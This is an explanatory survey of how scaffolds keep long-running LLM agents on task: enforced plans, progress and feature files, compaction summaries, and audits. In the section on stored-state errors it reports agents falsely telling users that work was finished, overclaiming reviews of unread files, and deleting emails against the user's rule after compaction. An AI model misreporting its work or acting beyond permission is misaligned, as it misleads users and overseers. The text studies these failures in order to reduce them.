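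During the run, Soteria's monitor blocks every tool call that would break a rule. The plan is normally advisory, so the model is given the remaining steps but may depart from them. A strict mode allows only the transitions in the plan. Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents broke no rules, while the best alternative followed the rules in at most 93% of runs. The monitor guarantees this result if the rules are correct. A language model drafted the rules and people checked them. Better evidence for the plan is that Soteria's agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative on average. An agent can get stuck if its calls are refused and it has no plan to show it another way to proceed.

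### Plans as text compared with matching executors

Oota and colleagues tested whether a plan works better when it controls the program than when it is only in the prompt. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on household tasks in ALFWorld, bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. There were three conditions:

- No plan: the model works in a ReAct loop.
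- Plan as text: the model chooses a type of plan and writes one, which goes into the prompt of the same loop.
- Routed plan: the model chooses a type of plan, and the program sends the task to an executor built for that type.

The model could choose from four types of plan. A predefined plan never changes, while a sequential plan can change after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and divides those again. A search plan consists of several complete alternatives. The program tries each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt.

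For plans given as text, a program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the share of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 53–92% | 62–73% | 33–48% | 66–85% |
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% | 59–69% |
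| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% | 40–64% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% | 18–52% |
| Over 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% | 5–33% |
| All plans | 22–27% | 28–45% | 12–25% | 42–68% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks, but the full results run from 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified to 67.9% for DeepSeek on WebArena.

Longer plans should pass the check less often, because one missing step is enough to fail it. If an agent kept each step with probability 0.85, it would keep all of a three-step plan 61% of the time and all of a ten-step plan 20% of the time. The figures are also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and the program agreed with them about as well as they did with each other.

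Oota and colleagues report that matching executors raised DeepSeek's success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Those higher figures come from the best of the four executors on each benchmark, which the researchers identified from the results. The full set for DeepSeek gives a better idea of what produced the gains:

| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
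|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| No plan, three attempts and a judge | 52.6% | 41.0% |
| Plan as text | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Predefined executor | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Sequential executor | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Search executor | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Executor chosen by the model | 72.1% | 41.5% |

The executors also differ in how much computation they use. The search executor averaged 3.3 attempts per ALFWorld task. These extra attempts don't explain most of its advantage, since three attempts with the same judge but no plan reached only 52.6%. The hierarchical executor made one attempt, though it used more model calls and tokens than the ReAct loop.

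The predefined and sequential executors come closest to testing enforcement alone, although the sequential executor also had a replanner. They beat the plan as text by 8 and 15 percentage points on ALFWorld, but by only 1 and 4 on SWE-bench Verified. Enforcing the order probably helped, but much of the main reported gain came from dividing the work or trying alternatives.

Oota and colleagues didn't score the order of steps in routed runs, because the program always gives the model the steps in the planned order. The model may not follow each step, though, since most of the executors' prompts call it a "HINT" and tell the model to ignore it if the task requires something else.

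Many routed runs also ended with steps undone. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had 13.7 steps on average, and the agent completed about two of those steps within its limits. DeepSeek still fixed more bugs than any other executor, so its success can't have come from carrying out whole plans.

The models were poor at choosing a type of plan. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, using the best single executor for every task beat the model's own choices. In ten of the combinations, Oota and colleagues also shuffled those choices among the tasks, keeping the number of each type the same. The original choices did not do significantly better than the shuffled ones. Letting DeepSeek reason before choosing lowered its ALFWorld success rate from 72.1% to 65.6%. Showing it examples of tasks and suitable plans raised the rate to about 80%, with or without reasoning.

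### The same task record, shown or enforced

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) isolated the effect of enforcement more cleanly by keeping the type of plan the same. The agent managed a simulated purchasing project over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned finished steps again. The agent had to carry out each step once, after its prerequisites, unless the user explicitly ordered a repeat. A run succeeded only if it contained no errors.

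| What reached Qwen3-235B, in projects of ten steps | Success | Success with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist in every prompt | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction for the current request, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, with forbidden steps blocked | 98% | 95% |

In one run with the checklist, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then repeated it. The instruction prevented this error by specifying what the record meant for that request.

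With blocking, the score depends mainly on the program. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an agent that attempted every requested step would succeed 99% of the time with the same blocking. Blocking's advantage over instructions also shrinks under a more lenient scoring rule, which doesn't count a step as executed when the agent quotes the step's code while refusing to carry it out.

The program could refuse a step but couldn't make the model carry one out, so most of the remaining errors were omissions. It also had to work out which step each request referred to. When another model reworded the requests, this matching became less accurate, and success with blocking fell from 100% to 78%. The two versions without matching were unaffected.

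Blocking raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% on an airline customer-service benchmark. It lowered the score of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B from 63% to 55% on PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise from free text when a task is due. The program often got this wrong and blocked tasks that were due. Enforcement therefore suits rules that code can apply reliably, such as "publish only after the tests pass", better than rules such as "publish when the shop looks ready".

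### Removing the stored commitment

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, removed the enforced plan from an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules it has to discover. Language models propose goals, hypotheses and actions, and a program called the Executive controls their status. A hypothesis counts as tested only if the model recorded a prediction before acting and the program compared it with what happened. The program also compiles a plan and keeps it in a commitment store, which guides the agent's actions.

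Goal abandonment was 0.00 with the store and 1.00 without it. This score counts only turns for which a reference plan had a step. It is the share of those turns on which the agent neither took the action in the plan nor reached its target. Arjmandi concludes that, without the store, the agent abandons the plan it would otherwise have followed.

However, the agent without the store had never seen that plan. The program worked out in the background what the full system would have planned, and compared the agent's actions with it. An agent steadily pursuing a different and better plan could also score 1.00. The score of 0.00 is unsurprising, since code carries out the stored plan. The experiment didn't include a third version, with the plan in the prompt but no code to carry it out, which would have separated the effect of enforcing the plan from the effect of knowing it.

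The result also comes from a single game. Arjmandi ran the version without the store three times, and only two of those runs produced a reference plan. Arjmandi reports that none of the project's 52 runs completed a level, with or without the store. The experiment shows that code can keep an agent on a plan, but gives no evidence that doing so helped it win.

A second test removed a component that repeated each goal next to the objects it concerned. The agent still made no errors about which object it was acting on, because code determined what each click had hit. An earlier bug in that code had assigned 96 clicks in one run to the wrong objects, which looked like drift by the model. Moving a decision into code can prevent one kind of model error, but it can also introduce bugs.

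### What enforcement leaves to the model

Program code provides its strongest guarantee by limiting which actions the agent can take. If the code blocks the publishing command until the tests pass, and there is no other way to reach the server, the agent cannot publish early, however misleading its history is. Decision theorists call removing an option in advance "precommitment".

A program can also enforce the order in which steps start. It can enforce coverage too, in the sense that it won't record the plan as finished while a step is open. Liu and colleagues found that models often skipped or reordered the phases of a plan in the prompt, and a program can prevent this. But it can't ensure that the run finishes. An agent that never produces a working checkout will stay in that state until its budget runs out.

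Closing finished steps can also prevent some self-defeating choices. In the earlier example of the two payment companies, the second session couldn't have replaced A with B if the program had marked the payment step as done and blocked further changes to it. The same block would keep the potter with A even if A's fees doubled, unless the program could reopen the step.

The model still determines the content of each step. The state machine lets the model edit files during the checkout step, whether the model builds a checkout with or without accounts. A stricter condition, such as a test purchase by a buyer without an account, would catch this mistake, but the potter or her agent would have to think of it beforehand. The model would still choose the layout, the wording and the payment company.

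Zhang and colleagues observed a similar problem in a version of their experiment that used real tools. When the user asked for a step whose prerequisites were unfinished, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the prerequisites itself and then the step. The program allowed every call because each was valid when the agent made it, but the user had asked for only one. Blocking every step except the one requested eliminated these errors and raised success from 88% to 96%.

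## Goal files and progress notes that last across sessions

Program code can keep the potter's agent in the checkout step until a test payment succeeds. If the session ends before then, the agent starts the next one in the right step but has to read files to find out what it already tried, which payment company it chose and how much of the code works.

### Anthropic's feature list and progress file

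Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 ran in a loop, with compaction, to build a copy of the company's chat website, claude.ai. The model failed in two main ways. First, it tried to build the whole application at once and often ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session found half-finished, undocumented code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the basic application to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this because the summaries didn't always contain clear instructions. Second, later in the project, a new session would see that a lot already worked and declare the job finished.

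Anthropic's solution gives the agent one prompt in the first session, when it is called the initializer agent, and another in all later sessions, when it is called the coding agent. The system prompt, the tools and the rest of the scaffold stay the same. The first session sets up four things, including a repository in Git, a program that records each saved version of a project.

| What the first session creates | Problem it addresses | What later sessions do with it |
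|---|---|---|
| Feature list in JSON | Building everything at once, or stopping too early | Choose one unfinished feature and mark it as passing after a test |
| Progress file, `claude-progress.txt` | Guessing what earlier sessions did | Read it at the start and add a summary at the end |
| Git repository | Bugs and undocumented changes | Read the recent history, save working code and undo bad changes |
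| Start-up script, `init.sh` | Working out how to run the application | Start the server and test the basic functions |

The feature list expands the user's request into descriptions that a tester could check. For the copy of claude.ai, it had more than 200 entries, each with a `passes` field that started as `false`. An agent in a later session could therefore see how much was missing even if the application looked complete.

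The prompt allows the coding agent to change only the `passes` fields and strongly warns it against removing or editing tests. Anthropic chose JSON because it found that the model was less likely to overwrite or wrongly change a JSON file than a Markdown text file. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format doesn't prevent such edits. The rule is advisory, although a program could enforce it by rejecting any change outside the `passes` fields.

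In each later session, the agent first checks which folder it is in and reads the progress file, the Git history and the feature list. It then starts the server and tests something basic, such as sending a chat message, because if an earlier session left the application broken, adding a feature would probably make things worse. The agent then builds one feature, tests it, commits the code with a description of the change and updates the progress file.

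Claude needed separate instructions for testing. It would check its code with small automated tests or direct requests to the server, and miss that a feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic reports that performance improved dramatically when Claude could control a browser and was told to test as a person would. Some bugs remained, especially in features that used the browser's built-in alert boxes, which Claude couldn't see.

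Anthropic explains why the developers added each file, but it reports no success rates and no comparison with a file removed, so we can't tell how much each file helped.

### One session on the potter's shop

Suppose the potter's agent uses this design, and its feature list contains these entries after five sessions:

```json
[
  {
    "description": "A buyer can put a bowl in the basket",
    "steps": ["Open a product page", "Click 'Add'", "Check the total"],
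    "passes": true
  },
  {
    "description": "A buyer can pay by card without an account",
    "steps": ["Open the shop in a new browser",
              "Buy a bowl with a test card",
              "Check that no page asks for a login"],
    "passes": false
  },
  {
    "description": "A buyer receives a receipt by email",
    "steps": ["Buy a bowl with a test card", "Open the test inbox"],
    "passes": false
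  }
]
```

The sixth session builds the checkout and carries out the three steps in a browser. Afterwards, the second entry reads:

```json
  {
    "description": "A buyer can pay by card without an account",
    "steps": ["Open the shop in a new browser",
              "Buy a bowl with a test card",
              "Check that no page asks for a login"],
    "passes": true
  }
```

The session also adds three lines to the progress file:

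```
Session 6: card checkout works without an account.
Payment company: A, because it charges less on small orders.
Next: email receipts. The test inbox is not set up yet.
```

The list now protects the potter's rule about accounts better than her original sentence did, because any later session can repeat the test. It does much less to stop the seventh session from replacing payment company A with B, because every entry could still pass after the switch. Only the progress file contains a reason to keep A, and the model may ignore it.

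A detailed list also preserves the first session's mistakes, such as an unwanted entry for customer accounts. Prabaker and Wilson of Anthropic reported that early lists with hundreds of features had forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes a design that postpones more of these decisions. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, but leaves out most technical details because an early mistake in them could affect all the later work. A generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests it.

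The generator builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what to build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". These contracts contain the kind of detail that the first session used to write for the whole project. After the sprint, the evaluator uses the application in a browser and grades it on several criteria. If any grade is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

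Anthropic separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work. The evaluator was also too lenient at first, and its prompt had to be revised several times. Prabaker and Wilson say that the evaluator doesn't receive the generator's reasoning, which could pass on the generator's mistaken confidence. The scaffold regularly puts the original specification back into both agents' contexts, and the planner doesn't keep rewriting it, so the agents can negotiate the details of a feature while the overall description of the product stays fixed.

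Anthropic tested the design by asking for a program for making retro video games. The single-agent figures below come from yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*.

| Run | Model | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 | Looked plausible, but the game ignored the keyboard |
| Game maker, three agents | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 | Playable, with some faults in the physics |
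| Music program, simplified design | Opus 4.6 | About 4 hours | $124 | Could produce a short song |

For the game maker, the planner wrote a specification with 16 features, which the agents built in ten sprints. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The result was clearly better than the single agent's, but each approach was run only once, and the multi-agent run cost 22 times as much. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the specification and contracts rather than from more testing and repair.

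Anthropic dropped several parts of its scaffolds as its models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when its context was filling up, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't solve the problem, so the 2025 scaffold cleared the context and started a new session with a handover file. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the three agents could work in one continuous session with compaction. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson date the change to the next model, Opus 4.6.

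When Anthropic first tried to simplify the three-agent design, it cut too much at once and couldn't match the original results. It then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, it dropped the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The evaluator now checked the application after the build instead of after every sprint. Anthropic kept the planner because the generator built fewer features without one.

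The evaluator remained useful for work near the limit of what the model could do alone. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. For easier work, it was an unnecessary expense. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date. Anthropic mostly removed the rules about when to start afresh and how to divide the work, but the agents still used shared files.

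### The Ralph loop and Codex's plan files

Geoffrey Huntley's method for long projects needs much less machinery. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, which takes its name from a character in *The Simpsons*, he reduces it to one line of code that sends the same prompt to a coding agent again and again:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Each repetition starts with a new context. The model reads the specifications and a to-do list called `fix_plan.md`, chooses the most important item and works only on that. It then tests the code, updates the list and saves the changes. Huntley accepts that the model must reread the specifications every time because he finds that results get worse as the context fills up.

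Unlike AutoGPT, Huntley's loop doesn't feed the agent's earlier messages back to the model, so a mistake can reach the next session only through the code and other files. For example, the agent may miss an existing function when it searches the code and write a second version, which stays in the code for the next session.

Huntley, who used the method to build a programming language, treats the specifications as authoritative and the to-do list as disposable. In his planning prompt, he warns the model that the list "may be incorrect" and has it compare the code with the specifications to find what is missing. He has thrown the list away and had the model write a new one several times. Errors in the specifications lasted longer. One specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways, and he noticed only after a month, when the agent had wasted a lot of time. He also reports waking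 up to code that no longer compiled.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a plugin named after Ralph Wiggum that repeats the task without the fresh context that Huntley's loop provides. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the plugin keeps the agent in one session and uses compaction. When the model tries to stop before the work is complete, the program sends it back to the task, up to a maximum number of repetitions.

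OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) puts the goal, the plan and the notes in a single document for Codex. The document has to explain its terms and repeat any assumptions it relies on, so that someone with only the document and the current code can finish the project. It includes a timestamped checklist, a section for unexpected findings and a log of decisions and the reasons for them. If the model changes course, it has to update every affected section and add a note explaining why. OpenAI reports that a very similar document enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from one prompt.

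The decision log could stop the potter's agent from switching back and forth between payment companies. If the agent was about to return from company B to company A, it would find B's advantages in the log and could check whether they still applied. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) recommends decision notes to avoid this "oscillation".

Choi, who works at OpenAI, had GPT-5.3-Codex build a design tool in a run of about 25 hours. It used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Choi divided the stored state into four files:

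- `Prompt.md` fixed the goal, the constraints and the conditions for being finished, so that the agent wouldn't build "something impressive but wrong".
- `Plan.md` contained milestones, tests and decision notes. If a test failed, the agent had to repair the fault before moving on.
- `Implement.md` told the agent to follow the plan and keep its changes within the scope of each milestone.
- `Documentation.md` recorded progress, decisions and known problems, so that a person could return after several hours and see what had happened.

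Choi credits these files with preventing drift. However, there was no run without them for comparison, and the model may have been good enough to stay on task for that long without the files.

### Goal and task commands in 2026

In spring 2026, Codex and Claude Code both gained a `/goal` command that keeps the agent working without a new prompt from the user. Codex's version came out in April, and Willison described it as OpenAI's own Ralph loop. According to gihyo.jp (2026), Codex's version was experimental until 21 May.

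OpenAI's documentation says that Codex uses the text of the goal as both the first prompt and the test for completion. A new conversation about the same project doesn't inherit the goal, so the potter would still need a file if she wanted a separate session next month to follow the rule about accounts. To guard against the empty loops that troubled AutoGPT's users, Codex suppresses the next automatic turn if the current one doesn't use any tools.

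Claude Code added its command in version 2.1.139, in May. After each turn, a small, fast model checks whether the user's condition holds, and if it doesn't, the agent starts another turn. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the goal also ends if the checking model judges it impossible or if an error occurs that the user has to fix. The checking model reads only the conversation and can't open files or run commands, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. The condition "No page asks for a login" would work if the agent ran the purchase test and the result appeared in the conversation.

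Claude Code's newer task lists can outlast a conversation. According to notes by dsebastien, the program saves them in a folder on the user's computer, and several sessions can work from the same list. The tasks survive compaction, and when one session updates a task, the program sends the change to the other sessions.

### Experiments on state in files

*InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without stored files. Its framework rebuilds the context at every step from the workspace and the last few actions (usually ten), so the context stays about the same size while the files grow. When the agent needs something from a long document, a separate model call reads the document and returns only the answer.

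The agent had to read 80 academic papers, summarise each one and rate its relevance. Coverage was the number of papers whose summary made at least one statement based on the paper's content, beyond its title and publication details. In the version without stored files, the agent relied on a compressed history. The table gives average coverage over repeated runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

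| Model | State in files | Compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 (15–80) | 3.2 (1–7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 (80–80) | 21.1 (20–25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0 (80–80) | 27.7 (11–77) |

These differences are large, and the two stronger models covered every paper in every run when they had files. Claude Code, also with Sonnet 4.5, can write files but averaged only 29.1 papers. One likely reason is that InfiAgent rereads its files at every step, whereas Claude Code largely lets the model decide when to write and reread notes. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that commercial agents may stop early to save time or money.

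The task was also well suited to files because it had 80 separate items, and a simple list could show which ones remained. Unlike the emails in the trading simulation, the papers gave the agent no reason to pursue a different goal. The experiment is good evidence that files help an agent get through a long list, but it doesn't test whether they keep the agent on its goal under pressure. Coverage also doesn't measure the quality of the summaries.

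*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a subject and then editing a slide presentation. Its scaffold divides a request into at most six subtasks. Later subtasks receive a short answer and a list of output files from earlier ones instead of the full transcript. A final check compares the finished work with the original request and sends it back for repair if something is missing.

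The researchers turned the division into subtasks and the final check on and off separately, using GLM-5.2 as the model.

| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes |

Each part alone added 3.3 percentage points and both together added 5.0, so they probably prevented some of the same failures. The final check used far fewer resources than the other part. In one task, the subtask that should have edited the slides failed with a file error. The check found that the presentation was missing, and the repair stage produced it. The full version sent nine tasks for repair and recovered six of them. Still, the version with only the final check beat the full version on 17 tasks, and the small difference between 0.804 and 0.821 could be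 due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues left the agent's memory on in all four versions. When they tried turning it off, contexts overflowed or the agent lost information it needed, and tasks didn't finish. This suggests that the scaffold needs the memory, but the scores don't measure how much the memory contributes.

Compaction caused no visible harm in this experiment. The scaffold compacted the history in 35 of the 104 tasks, and the number of compactions barely correlated with the score. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' results, but OneDayAgent keeps the original request and the most recent steps outside the summary. It also averaged only about 52 tool calls per task, while the literature review took hundreds of steps.

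### Files compared with compaction summaries

Files and compaction summaries both leave things out. The model can write a note in a file as soon as it makes a decision, while the reasons are still in its context, whereas a summary has to cover a long stretch of work at once. But to write useful notes, the model must recognise what a later session will need. Huntley therefore has the model write down why each test exists, and Prabaker and Wilson recommend a log that includes failed repairs, so that the next session doesn't try them again.

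Text in a file stays the same until someone changes it, whereas the model rewrites a summary at each compaction. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, the first compaction lost about as many rules as the next nine together, so a rule that survived the first summary had a fair chance of lasting. The same may be true of a mistake that gets into the first summary.

Files are easier to inspect and correct than summaries. The potter can open the feature list and delete an entry she never asked for, a program can read the `passes` fields, and the Git history shows which session changed them. A summary is normally used only in the conversation that produced it. But files can become outdated. If a session ends after changing the code and before updating its notes, the next session reads notes that describe the code before the change. Anthropic's test at the start of each session can reveal the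 mismatch if the change broke something basic.

An error in a file can reach more sessions, including ones that run at the same time. Yu and colleagues warn that if one agent writes something false and no check catches it, later agents may build on it. The harm depends on the entry. If the potter's list wrongly marks a working checkout as `false`, the next session tests it and loses a few minutes. If the list wrongly marks email receipts as `true`, no later session has a reason to choose that feature, and the test at the start may not include it.

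A correction spreads just as widely, since every later session that reads the file receives it. Huntley can also replace a bad to-do list completely, because the code and specifications contain enough information to write a new one. A bad specification is harder to detect because the agent judges everything else against it. Huntley, rather than the agent, found the conflicting keyword.

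## Errors in the stored state and how completion is checked

A mistake in a stored record can last as long as the record does, because the agent treats the record as correct in later sessions. The mistake may be a task wrongly marked as done, a false fact in a note, an outdated plan, or a goal whose wording has changed.

### Tasks marked as done that aren't

Agents often report finishing work that they haven't finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program checked whether each run had left the company's database in the correct state. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent told the customer that the job was done. One agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database.

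The share was 45% for airline tasks, 47% for retail and 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This suggests that a second party with access to the facts discourages false reports, although telecom was the only such setting and may differ in other ways. Across models, the share ranged from 13% to 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest share and tended to generate arguments that a task was complete instead of checking.

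Advani's second benchmark is closer to a task list because the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a status field. In 1,879 failed runs by older models such as GPT-4o, the agent wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. This figure excludes runs with no status and agent designs that always wrote "success".

A report can be false even when every detail in it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done", but had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one the user's request was about. Agents also often fail to report skipped work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full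 review or didn't mention the gap. Such a report becomes an error in the stored state when a scaffold copies it into a record such as a JSON feature list.

### False facts and outdated plans

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played Pokémon Blue with three stored goals and regular summaries of its progress. In this game, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine, but in later remakes of a game from the same series, he wants a special tea. The model confused the versions and spent many hours looking for the tea, which doesn't exist in the game it was playing.

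Errors like this lasted because false information entered both the goals and the summaries, which *Gemini 2.5* calls "context poisoning". The scaffold ran a second copy of the model every 25 turns to point out hallucinations, but this copy sometimes contributed to the agent's fixations. It received the same context as the agent, including the false information. Before the next run, the developer told the model to act like a new player and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several such errors but may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

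A plan can also fail to match what has happened. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, and deliveries arrived several days after each order. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and told its assistant to stock the machine with goods that weren't there. It eventually decided to close the business, and when the simulation kept charging the daily fee of $2, it tried to contact the FBI. The simulation sent an email when goods arrived, so a plan to stock the machine only after this email would have avoided the first error.

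The agent had a scratchpad and two databases for notes. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in the scratchpad but never read them again, so the summaries couldn't correct its beliefs. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between failures and when the context filled up. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

Sometimes the agent's source is out of date. In a run from *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to record the status of 40 sales leads. It took one status from a customer record that a newer email had superseded. A separate check at the end of the run found the error, and the agent corrected it.

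### Goals reworded in summaries

*Lost in Context Compaction* reports 100 runs of a test in which a user asked an email agent to suggest messages to delete, but not to act without permission. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. In 28 of those runs, the summary had dropped the user's rule. One summary also described the task as deleting promotional messages and spam. When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, 13 agents still deleted messages, perhaps because the summary still described a different task.

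Repeated summaries can remove more of the goal. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project constraints in a conversation and simulated three rounds of compaction with more work in between. On average, 46% of the constraints remained correct and 53% disappeared. Each constraint departed from the usual choice, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, and when one disappeared, the model used the usual choice instead. The potter's rule about accounts is vulnerable for the same reason, because many shops require an account and a checkout that did so would not look odd in a later session.

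A summary can introduce a new error at any compaction, so the wording doesn't always drift gradually. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) analysed 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working in simulated apps. Up to 67.7% of the entries under "Open TODOs" had no source in the results of the agent's actions or in the previous summary. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but each summary had about four of them, so the model kept adding new ones.

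In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary. In 15 runs, the entry had reworded a constraint in a way that changed its meaning. One user wanted to send a friend the film titles she had asked for. The summary shortened this to sending her "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. The scaffold had kept the user's original request in the context throughout, so preserving the exact words of a goal doesn't prevent the agent from following a reworded copy.

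One remedy is to store the user's constraints separately from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a separate program extracted the constraints and attached them to the compacted context. This preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. Min and Chen instead had a judge model look for the source of each summary entry and delete entries without one, which raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

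### How six missing events affect later tasks

Yang and colleagues give the example of a calendar import that saved only eight of 14 events. Suppose the events are craft markets where the potter sells her work, each on a different Saturday in the next 20 weeks. She asks her agent to import them, choose a free Saturday for a pottery workshop, book a hall and invite her students.

| Task | What the agent finds | What it records |
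|---|---|---|
| Import calendar | 14 events in the file and no error message | "Done" |
| Choose a Saturday | 12 Saturdays with no event | "Workshop on 5 June" |
| Book a hall | The hall is available on 5 June | "Done, deposit paid" |
| Invite students | A list of addresses | "Done" |

The calendar shows 12 free Saturdays, but six of them are market days. If the agent picks one of the 12 at random, it has a 50% chance of choosing a market day. It carries out the last three tasks correctly given the calendar, so checking them against the calendar would reveal no errors.

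The later entries also make the mistake harder to question. In the next session, the agent finds a paid deposit and a list of invited students, which are good reasons to keep 5 June, and nothing prompts it to count the events again. The mistake also becomes harder to fix. Right after the import, the agent would only have to add six events. By the end, it would also have to cancel the hall, perhaps lose the deposit, and write to the students.

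### Auditing each step before recording it

LongHorizon-Harness, a scaffold that Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LongHorizon-Harness*, checks each piece of work before updating the stored state. It divides the work among three roles, each with its own context. In simplified form:

```
record ← all requirements in the task, marked "pending"
audits ← empty
repeat up to 25 times
    decision, subtask ← manager(task, record, audits)
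    if decision is not "execute": stop
    report ← executor(task, record, subtask)
    discard the executor's history
    audit  ← auditor(task, record, subtask, report)
    audits ← audits + audit
    record ← manager_update(record, audit)
```

The manager maintains the record and writes each subtask and its completion conditions, but has no access to the computer. The executor does the work and writes a short report. The auditor receives this report but not the executor's history. It inspects the files and applications itself, but isn't allowed to change them. If the scaffold detects that the auditor has changed something relevant, the manager can't use that audit to mark anything as completed.

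In the potter's case, the first subtask might require every event in the file to appear in the calendar. The executor reports a successful import. The auditor counts 14 events in the file and eight in the calendar, so the import stays "pending" and the next executor has to add the other six. The manager moves on to choosing a Saturday only after that. If the manager had asked only for an import without error messages, the auditor could have correctly confirmed that condition and overlooked the missing events.

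Discarding the executor's history removes failed attempts that the next executor might copy. In one test, an ordinary agent noticed that a dialog box in a network-analysis program wasn't responding, but kept trying to use it for more than 400 steps. LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failure and the evidence that was still missing. Later executors collected that evidence, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. However, discarding the history also loses any useful detail that isn't in the report, the audit or the files.

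The table shows the share of tasks completed with and without the scaffold. WeaveBench tasks combine work in graphical windows and on the command line, while Terminal-Bench tasks use only the command line. OSWorld 2.0 consists of desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

| Test and model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
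| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The last row corresponds to 7 and 12 tasks. The paper's abstract gives slightly lower percentages, but the individual scores match the table.

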